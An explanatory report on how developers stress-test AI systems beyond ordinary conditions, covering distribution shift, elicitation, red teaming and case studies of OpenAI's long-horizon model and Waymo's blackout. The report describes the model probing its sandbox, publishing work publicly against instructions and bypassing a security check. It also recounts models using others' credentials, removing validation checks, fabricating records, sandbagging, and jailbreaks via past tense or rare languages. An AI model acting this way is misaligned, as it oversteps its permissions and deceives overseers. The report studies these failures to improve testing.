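# Developer testing of AI systems under extreme and out-of-distribution conditions

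## What extreme and out-of-distribution testing is, and who does it

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, mostly with typical questions, short tasks, and cooperative users. In extreme and out-of-distribution testing, a developer deliberately goes beyond ordinary use to find out where a system starts to fail, and how badly. These tests cover very long tasks, large computing budgets, determined attackers, unfamiliar data, and failures so rare that a test of normal size would probably miss them. The results help the developer decide whether to release the system, to whom, and with what protections.

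Suppose a company builds an office assistant and tests it on 1,000 everyday customer tasks, such as summarising a memo or booking a room, and it passes them all. A customer then connects it to a payment system and the controls of a server, neither of which the company ever tried with it, and leaves it alone for three days to clear a backlog of invoices. The test results are good evidence that the assistant can handle everyday tasks, but a very poor guide to how it will behave over three days alone with those tools.

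### Leaving the operating envelope

In statistics, a distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. The company's test distribution included many short clerical tasks and no payments. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data or situations on which the developer trained or tested the system. The boundary is not sharp, because every real request differs a little from every test item. When the training data include a large part of the public internet, nobody can say exactly what counts as unlike.

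A more practical idea is the operating envelope, which is the range of inputs, tasks, tools, durations and users for which someone has shown the system's behaviour to be acceptable. The envelope depends on evidence, so it is usually narrower than the range of things the system can do. The assistant may well handle payments perfectly, but payments are outside its envelope because nobody has checked. Conditions at or beyond the envelope's edge are called the extreme regime, and a stress test deliberately pushes a system there to find where it breaks.

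An AI system can end up outside its normal operating conditions in four ways, the most obvious of which is an unfamiliar input. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that current systems do worse in languages that are rare in their training data and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces. The protections that developers add late in training can have the same weakness, so a system sometimes complies with a harmful request in an uncommon language that it would refuse in English.

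Unlike an ordinary user, who comes across a bad input by accident, an attacker searches for one by trying an input, looking at the answer and trying again. The inputs need not look strange. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers got past safety training simply by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker knows the defence and revises the attack in response to it.

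Running a system for more steps, more hours or with more computing power can take it outside the conditions it was tested under, even with no attacker and no unusual input, because it has more opportunity to do something that nobody saw in shorter tests. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

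Scale increases the number of uses without changing any single use. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each person sent one request a week, and one request in a million produced a dangerous answer, there would be 700 dangerous answers a week. A test of 1,000 requests would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing even one.

The hypothetical customer's setup involves two of the four conditions, new tools and a long run. A supplier who hid instructions to the assistant in an invoice would add an adversary, and 10,000 firms copying the setup would add scale.

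A little notation helps to explain why a good average is such weak evidence about all this. Write f(x) for the chance that the system fails on input x. A test score estimates the average of f over the test distribution. A payment instruction, which the testers never sampled, has a weight of zero in that average, so f could be 0 or 1 there and the score would come out the same. An attacker has no interest in the average and looks for the largest value of f, wherever it is. In a long task the quantity of interest is the chance of at least one failure along the way, which for n steps, each with failure chance p, is

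1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in one action out of 10,000. It would get through 1,000 single-action tests without a serious error about 90% of the time. Over three days, at one action a minute, it takes 4,320 actions, and the chance of at least one serious error is about 35%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. That may make the system look worse than it is if it catches its own mistakes, or better than it is if one early mistake spoils everything after it.

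Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, were similar to those of more reliable models, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

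### What a test measures

Suppose the company tests its assistant with the payment system after all. It could be testing any of three things, which are easy to confuse. If it is testing capability, it checks whether the assistant can empty the account when someone tells it to and gives it every help. If it is testing propensity, or what a system tends to do, it checks whether the assistant makes transfers that nobody requested when left alone with the invoices. If it is testing safeguards, it checks whether anything stops the money from leaving when the assistant attempts such a transfer or a thief talks it into one. Safeguards include the refusal training, filters, monitors and access limits that should prevent harmful use or behaviour.

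In capability testing, the concern is that scores will be too low. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out a system's strongest performance. The result can vary with the computing budget and the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model works. Models can also perform worse in tests than in other settings, which is known as sandbagging and which researchers have so far observed in experiments.

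*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies test for capabilities that could lead to the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons. The quickest method compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considered safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can stop there. A more thorough method tests whether the model can supply a skill that experts believe a novice would need to cause serious harm, such as laboratory technique. The most labor-intensive method simulates a large part of the threat from end to end. Novices attempt the key steps with and without the model, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. The report does not cover testing of safeguards or alignment (whether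 a model behaves as its makers intend), which suggests that the industry regards these as separate from capability testing.

A propensity test has to resemble real use, but models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently as a result. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, although one would expect a model to behave better when it notices that it is being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news article on the work, the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points; the test concerned whether a model heeds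 warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool.

The models' performance seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not change its performance significantly, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because it covers six models and the test cases only approximately match real ones, but it is enough to show that a propensity test can mislead in either direction.

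The usual way to test safeguards is red teaming, in which people or programs play an adversary and search for failures. Finding a failure is definite evidence of a weakness, but finding none shows much less, because the test is only as good as the attack. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a lack of findings as a sign of low risk, since bugs often escape teams with limited access or resources.

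The answers to the three questions depend on one another. If the assistant truly cannot operate the payment system, its inclinations and the bank's filters hardly matter for the risk of theft, but if it can, they are the only protection. This partly explains why the companies' published safety policies usually start with capability.

### How far the results predict behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues, who offer the nearest thing to an official view, are sceptical. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. One reason is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for instance, lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Another is that good scores fail to carry over to real use. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions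 in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. No one can list in advance all the ways people will use a general-purpose system. Mature safety-critical industries often hold their products to a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give a robust assurance of that kind for AI.

Their evidence stops at December 2025. OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model came later, and it fits.

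Professional testers are also pessimistic, with some reservations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said it was very hard to make sure that results hold outside the specific settings of the test. He also thought testing had produced fairly strong evidence that current systems which game their tasks are not doing so in pursuit of a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, counted test results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. These views are compatible, because test results are weak evidence but still stronger than the alternatives.

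### Who tests, and what the results decide

Developer-side evaluators do most of the testing. An evaluator of this kind is any person, team or AI model that tests a system on behalf of the company that built it. The main one is an internal team, which the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to keep suitably separate from the people who develop the model. Companies also hire specialists, such as biologists who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help anyone.

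Independent evaluation is testing or review by a body whose methods, conclusions and publication the developer does not control. Independence comes in degrees. Governments do some of this work. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time for capability assessments. Nonprofits do much of the rest. METR is a prominent one, and SecureBio concentrates on biology.

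In a newer arrangement called embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. According to NPR, Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a commercial interest in promoting Anthropic's products. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

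The tester is increasingly an AI model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three approaches, alongside fixed tests and monitoring models during training and use. According to Infobae, the auditors are AI agents (models that act through tools with little supervision), and OpenAI gives them a large amount of computing power to search for failures. They caught models using someone else's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked a task, and fabricating records without telling the user. Such an auditor can read far more than any human team, but it is less clear whether it notices faults it shares with the model under test. Bengio and colleagues point out that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

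The developer is the first to test a system, for practical reasons. The most capable systems often exist only inside the company for a time, and an outsider would need hundreds of millions of dollars to build an equivalent. The developer also knows what went into the training data and what went wrong during development, much of which it never publishes. It can start early, test repeatedly and change the model between rounds. Outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, a policy head at the research group Palisade told NPR. SecureBio had four working days with OpenAI's Astra model, though a voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

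Many developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. A test result that reaches such a threshold should trigger protections or delay the release. In a recent example, OpenAI placed both versions of GPT-6.2 at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and at "High" for biology and chemistry, and applied its strongest safeguards so far, according to the model's system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Developers normally fix the problems they find and then test again. In the same card, OpenAI reports adjusting what the models refuse after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak, or talk out of their restrictions.

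Developers sometimes act on inconclusive test results. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Some developers now plan to gather such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invented assistant, that use would include the payment system and the three unattended days, and the 1,000 passes would provide almost no evidence of safety in either.

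## Choosing which extreme and unfamiliar conditions to test

The company that makes the office assistant cannot test everything its customers might do, so it has to choose what to test. It will usually do better to start from the claim it wants to make about its product and work out what evidence that claim needs, rather than slightly extending the tests it already has.

### From a claim to a list of tests

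A usable claim might be that the assistant can clear a backlog of invoices, unattended for up to three days, without making a payment that nobody approved. A test could disprove this claim because it specifies a use, a time limit and a failure, whereas the claim that the assistant is "safe for office work" doesn't specify what would count against it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call an explicit statement of expected behaviour a contract and use stress tests to try to falsify it.

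The testers then list the ways in which use can vary. For an agent, seven dimensions are a reasonable start: the type of input, the language, the length of the task, the tools and permissions, the number of copies running, the skill of any attacker, and whether the users are the company's own staff or the public. For each dimension, the testers write down the range that earlier tests covered and the range that the claim needs. New tests should cover the part of the needed range that earlier tests missed. The assistant's table might look like this, with some details invented.

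| Dimension | Range tested so far | Range the claim needs | Test at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Clean, typed memos | Scanned invoices, some illegible or contradictory | Real invoices from suppliers new to the developers |
| Language | English | English and Polish | The same invoices in both languages |
| Task length | Up to 20 actions | 4,320 actions over three days | Full three-day runs, and a few of four days |
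| Tools and permissions | Calendar and documents | Payments up to £500 | A dummy bank account that also accepts larger sums |
| Copies running | One | Thousands, across many firms | 300 at once, all sending queries to one help desk |
| Attacker | None | A dishonest supplier | A skilled tester who hides instructions in invoices and keeps revising them |
| Users | The company's own staff | The public | A few customers, with every action logged |

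The "tested so far" column has to come from the test records, because people who have watched a system do well for months tend to remember a wider range of conditions than they tested. The claim also leaves out the server controls that the customer in the example connected, so the company should either add them to the table or block them.

Some of the edge tests go slightly past the claimed limits, to four days or to payments above £500, because customers exceed limits and the company needs to know whether the assistant then gets gradually worse or fails suddenly. If the budget does not cover every row, it makes sense to test in order of possible harm, starting with payments.

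Combinations are harder to test. Seven dimensions with three settings each (ordinary, at the edge of the claim and just past it) give 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. If each took three days to run, a single copy of the system would need about 18 years to run them all. Changing one dimension at a time takes only 15 runs, one ordinary run and two for each dimension, but then no run tests how an assistant that can make payments responds to a hidden instruction.

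Statisticians have a compromise called an orthogonal array, a plan in which every pair of settings from different dimensions occurs together in at least one run. For seven dimensions with three settings each, 18 runs are enough. The plan still misses many larger combinations. Each run contains 35 combinations of three settings, so 18 runs can cover at most 630 of the 945 possible combinations, or two-thirds. Testers can add some of the missing ones by hand, choosing those that could arise through a plausible chain of events. For example, the assistant could read a supplier's hidden instruction in Polish on the third night, thousands of actions after receiving its original orders.

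### Measuring performance under shift

Machine-learning researchers faced a simpler version of this problem, called distribution shift, long before there were agents. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. A tester can create a shift by holding out all the data from one hospital, camera or year during training and then testing on them. Testers can also corrupt ordinary inputs, for instance by adding noise to photographs. Corruption is easy to apply and control, but a model that handles it well may not handle the changes that happen in practice.

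The input distribution can shift just because the proportions of familiar inputs change. Suppose the assistant reads 98% of English invoices correctly and 60% of Polish ones. If 5% of the test invoices are Polish and the rest are English, its score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. At a firm with only Polish invoices, the same assistant would score 60%.

D'Amour and colleagues describe tests that reveal more than an average score. A stratified test divides the data into groups, such as English and Polish invoices, and compares the scores. A shifted test draws all its data from a different source, such as a new brand of scanner. A contrastive test changes one detail of a single input and checks whether the output changes only as it should. For example, moving the supplier's logo on an invoice should not change the amount to pay.

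Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS*, the best-known collection of realistic shifts. They assembled ten datasets with specialists in each field, trained standard models on them, and compared scores under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Five of the ten datasets are below. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the animal photographs, where the measure gives extra weight to rare species.

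| Task | Unfamiliar condition | Familiar score | Unfamiliar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in field photographs | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images (worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing names in program code | New codebases | 75.4 | 67.9 |

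The tumour model is the most troubling of these. A hospital that saw 93% in the developer's report would have had no reason to expect 70% on its own slides. Differences in how laboratories stain tissue may be enough to cause such a drop. Hospitals later had a similar experience in practice with a sepsis warning model sold by the records company Epic.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets with performance drops for WILDS, so the ten drops do not show how common such drops are. They also looked at shifts that had little effect on performance, including several in Amazon and Yelp reviews, and left those out. A developer can conclude from WILDS that a realistic shift may lower a model's score by 20 points, but not that it usually will.

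A model's score can also drop for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Wheat is harder to pick out where it grows densely, so a model may score worse in a new country because the fields there are denser. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the new setting, then tested both models on the same new data.

The assistant's makers could do the same with invoices. Suppose it scores 95% on English invoices and 70% on Polish ones, and a version trained partly on Polish invoices scores 85% on the Polish ones. Then unfamiliarity caused 15 points of the 25-point gap, and more Polish training data would recover them. The other 10 points are probably because the Polish invoices are harder, perhaps with worse scans, and the company may have to keep a person involved.

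Koh and colleagues examined records of police stops in New York and found that model accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so a lack of training data from those groups was probably not the cause. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

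Koh and colleagues also tried training methods meant to make models more robust to distribution shift, but most did not help, so developers at the time could measure the problem much better than they could fix it. The exception was toxic comment detection. The standard model's accuracy averaged 92.2% but fell to 56.0% on the demographic group it handled worst. A training method that focuses on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy to 70.0%.

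Results from the satellite data give some support to testing combinations, because differences between world regions appeared only when the test data also came from later years. In the Amazon reviews, combining shifts made little difference. Nobody can tell in advance which pairs will interact, which is a good reason to run the 18-run plan before trusting intuition about the rest.

### Equal scores, different models

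The model with the best score on ordinary held-out data can still fail under unfamiliar conditions. D'Amour and colleagues showed that a training process can be underspecified, meaning that it can produce many models that score equally well on that data but behave differently elsewhere.

Imagine a fraud filter that learns from old invoices. In those invoices, every fraud had both a changed bank account (a = 1) and a spelling mistake (s = 1), and every honest invoice had neither. The filter gives each invoice a score of

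w₁a + w₂s,

and it fits the old data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. One training run might end with all the weight on the account and another with all of it on the spelling. Both catch every fraud in the held-out data. Then a fraudster buys a spellchecker, so that s = 0. The first filter still catches everything and the second catches nothing, and no amount of further testing on old invoices would have told them apart.

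D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in working systems. They trained the same type of model on the same data several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the data. The models scored about the same on ordinary tests. The researchers then ran stress tests to check whether the models performed differently. They found evidence of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

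The spread between models is important because an underspecified training process produces a different fault each time it is run. By contrast, if a dataset contains a misleading clue, every good model will learn it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining it on the same photographs would presumably have produced the same fault. When the process is underspecified, a stress test passed in March is weak evidence about a version retrained in April, even if the data is unchanged and the ordinary scores match.

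It is unclear how much more results usually vary between training runs in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. Koh and colleagues found little extra variation in WILDS. When they excluded two datasets whose scores fluctuate because of small groups, the average standard deviation between repeated training runs was 2.6 points in unfamiliar conditions and 2.0 in familiar ones. They suggest that their models had an advantage because the training data came from many sites and the researchers chose between models using a separate set of unfamiliar data.

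Any developer can copy that arrangement by using one group of sites for training, a second for choosing between versions, and a third only for the final test. Once a team has tuned its model on the results from a site, that site is no longer a fair test of unfamiliar conditions.

All these models were small by today's standards, and each did one fixed task, so their specific results may not apply to current systems. The warning about ordinary scores still seems sound, but the evidence for current systems is different. An agent's developers may have no clean list of the "sites" in its training data, and the unfamiliar condition is often a longer or more complicated interaction. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a system can look safe in tests of a single exchange and still fail over many. They cite red-teaming studies in which attackers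 spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking messages. An agent that keeps a memory between tasks may also store false information during one task and treat it as established fact in a later one.

Their paper is a perspective piece without new measurements, so it supports testing whole runs but doesn't show how misleading a single-exchange score is. Tests can also make models look worse than they are in use. The six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study behaved worse in the safety test than in comparable real use. A developer therefore has to compare how its models behave in its own tests with how they behave in real use, as OpenAI did in 2026 after an unpleasant surprise.

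### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In July 2026 OpenAI described its staff's first use of a new general-purpose model inside the company. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model had been through the company's existing deployment tests. OpenAI limited and monitored access to it, and through that monitoring noticed behavior the tests had not revealed.

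In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for posting on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, should have prevented this. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its work. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

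In another case, the model was trying to solve a problem when it noticed that other systems had already submitted successful answers, which were private. It tried to access them, and when a security check blocked the attempt, it bypassed the check and told the user it was doing so.

These failures came more from the model's propensities than from its skill, although skill made them possible. The model had a legitimate task and pursued it past a limit someone had set. Earlier models mostly stopped at such obstacles and went back to the user.

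This helps to explain why tests built for shorter tasks missed the problem. If a model needs an hour of trying to get through a barrier, a thousand 20-minute tests would never show the failure, even though they add up to more than 330 hours. Running more short tests improves only the estimate of early failures. The formula for long tasks does not help either, because here the chance of failure at each step depends on what the model has already tried.

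OpenAI found two other reasons to test long runs. Many of its controls checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. Its models also became worse at remembering their instructions as a run went on, and a short test cannot detect forgetting that starts after the test ends.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests that resembled real use in content and length. It also trained the model to retain instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that tracks each whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The company reports that improvements on the incident-based tests coincided with safer behaviour in later use. This is encouraging because it suggests that test scores can predict behaviour when the tests resemble real use closely enough.

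Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents there were or how many were caught, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the severity ratings. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model could stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating was partly due to luck. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay cannot reproduce an incident exactly.

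A difficulty seen with WILDS also arises here. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the incidents were no longer unfamiliar. A stricter test would be to build the safeguards using half of the incidents and keep the other half hidden until the safeguards were finished. With only a handful of incidents, the result would be rough, but it would give some evidence of how the safeguards handle new failures as well as past ones.

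### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

The OpenAI case depended on the length of a run. On 20 December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had trouble with the number of copies, which is probably the dimension developers most easily overlook.

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant, a person at a call centre, to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo reported in its first account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

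In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that signals began to fail around noon but caused its cars no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 63, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

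Even when 96% of cars recover, the others can block emergency vehicles. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo was in its way. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

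Waymo revealed at a March 2026 hearing that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any one time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. A rough calculation assumes that each check takes an assistant one minute, all 70 assistants serve San Francisco, and all 829 cars are on the road together. These assumptions are invented, apart from the two totals. If each car asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving, the fleet sends about 40 requests a minute, and the assistants can keep up.

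Now suppose that dark signals make each car ask after every five minutes of driving. The assistants cannot clear more than 70 requests a minute, so a queue builds up. It levels off when each car stands still for W minutes per request, where

829 = 70 × (5 + W),

which gives W of about 6.8 minutes. With 50 cars in the same blackout there would be at most ten requests a minute and hardly any queue, and each car would wait about a minute. Testing one car at a dark signal, or even 50 cars at 50 dark signals, would show a system that works.

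Waymo does not mention a test of dark signals in either of its accounts, whether with one car or with hundreds. The company wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had been "effective during smaller outages", which describes their performance in use, not in a test. It told the regulator that the circumstances of the day were a "novel challenge" for the fleet. This is consistent with nobody having rehearsed them at that scale but does not prove it.

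Waymo has a formal idea of an envelope. It told a US Senate committee that it judges readiness for a specific set of driving conditions and a given "mileage scale". But mileage is a poor measure of this danger, because a hundred cars driving on a hundred ordinary days can cover the same distance as a much larger fleet on one bad evening, and only the larger fleet will queue for the same 70 people.

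Outside experts also pointed to problems beyond the individual car. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car in isolation.

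A mobile network failure may also have contributed. CBS News reported that the network failed and that cars lost contact with their base. In its accounts, Waymo blames the backlog of requests and does not mention a network failure. If CBS News is right, the cars faced a combination of unfamiliar conditions, and a test of dark traffic signals with perfect reception would have missed part of the problem, even with a thousand cars.

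Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which removes the cause of the queue, at least for power cuts. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The next failure, over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, was different. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

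A developer could have found at least part of the December problem with a queue calculation that takes a few minutes and needs only the number of cars, the number of assistants and a guess at how often cars would ask for help. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025. According to SFMTA, emergency dispatchers called the hotline five times that day, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Near misses like this are among the best sources of test conditions because nobody has to imagine them. SFMTA wants regulators to require driverless-car companies to rehearse emergencies with the city in tabletop exercises and, if the city asks, on the road. It also wants the plans to become more demanding as fleets grow.

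### Stating what remains untested

No table of dimensions is complete. The assistant's table has no row for memory kept between jobs, and it would not have had one for a power cut. OpenAI concedes that its test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. Developers sometimes discover a dimension only when something goes wrong on it.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency points out that large power cuts and earthquakes will certainly happen in the city, whatever the industry calls them. Many other untested conditions were also foreseeable, but developers left them out because they seemed remote or expensive to test. A developer can list these conditions. For those nobody has thought of, it can only acknowledge that they exist and watch for them once the system is in use, which is one reason to release a system in stages.

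The company behind the assistant might therefore attach a short statement to its claim, saying that it has tested unattended runs of up to three days, invoices in English and Polish, payments of up to £500, and 300 copies sharing one help desk. It would also say that it has not tested handwritten invoices, other languages, memory kept between jobs, more than 300 copies, or a failure of the bank's own systems. Finally, it would warn that even inside the tested range, it may have missed failures too rare to appear in so few runs.

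Few customers will read such a statement, so the company should build as much of it as possible into the product. The assistant can stop after three days, refuse a payment of £501 and pass a Hungarian invoice to a person. The company can set an alert for when the help desk starts to fall behind, as Waymo now does for its remote assistants. The company also knows that it must test again before it connects a 301st copy to that help desk.

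## Drawing out the strongest performance a system can produce

Before developers connect an AI assistant to real bank accounts, they want to know whether it could steal from one. A tester gives it a dummy account and tells it to move £50,000 to a stranger, and it fails. But it may have failed only because it ran out of computing budget halfway through, lost track of what it had already tried, or refused, and a thief would change whatever was holding it back and try again.

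A success is good evidence that a system can do something, while a failure may belong to the test setup. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore treats a success rate as a measurement of one configuration and not as a property of the model. Write A(s) for the success rate in setup s, which includes the harness, the tools, the budget, the number of attempts and any extra training. The company wants to know

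max A(s), over every setup s that a thief could afford.

Each test measures A at a single setup s. If that setup is weaker than the best one available to the thief, the result is too low. If it requires more resources than he has, the result may be too high.

A tester who runs a system only under a computing limit may wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability entirely. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a weak model solved 11.1% of program-repair tasks with unlimited computing, but none under any budget cap. All 108 capped runs ended because the budget ran out.

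### The harness and the tools

The clearest recent example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same model's scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

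| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000 and the best in the other cost about $19,000, so the stronger result was also cheaper. The harness and reasoning effort also interact. A tester who used only the Standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort matters a lot, but it hardly matters with the other harness. Tuning one setting at a time can therefore miss the best combination.

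OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its own model, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with this result.

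OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a low puzzle score, but a developer has less reason to question a low score on a dangerous skill, because it usually hopes for one.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, which is a reasonable aim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends choosing the harness to fit the claim. To show what a system can do, testers should use the strongest credible setup that a capable user would have. To show that one system beats another, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness for all or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. To show that safeguards hold, they should give the attacker the best harness that attacker could build.

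Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize regards the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which makes them a poor comparison with people who played without tools. For a theft test, the company needs to measure this combined performance, because a thief will have a computer that can run such tools.

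### The computing budget

Testers usually measure computing budgets in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The Last Ones, a test from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

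OpenAI reports in its guidance that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in AISI's cyber-range evaluation improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. AISI again saw performance continue to improve with larger budgets when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the exact gap is uncertain because the averages come from about ten runs per model.

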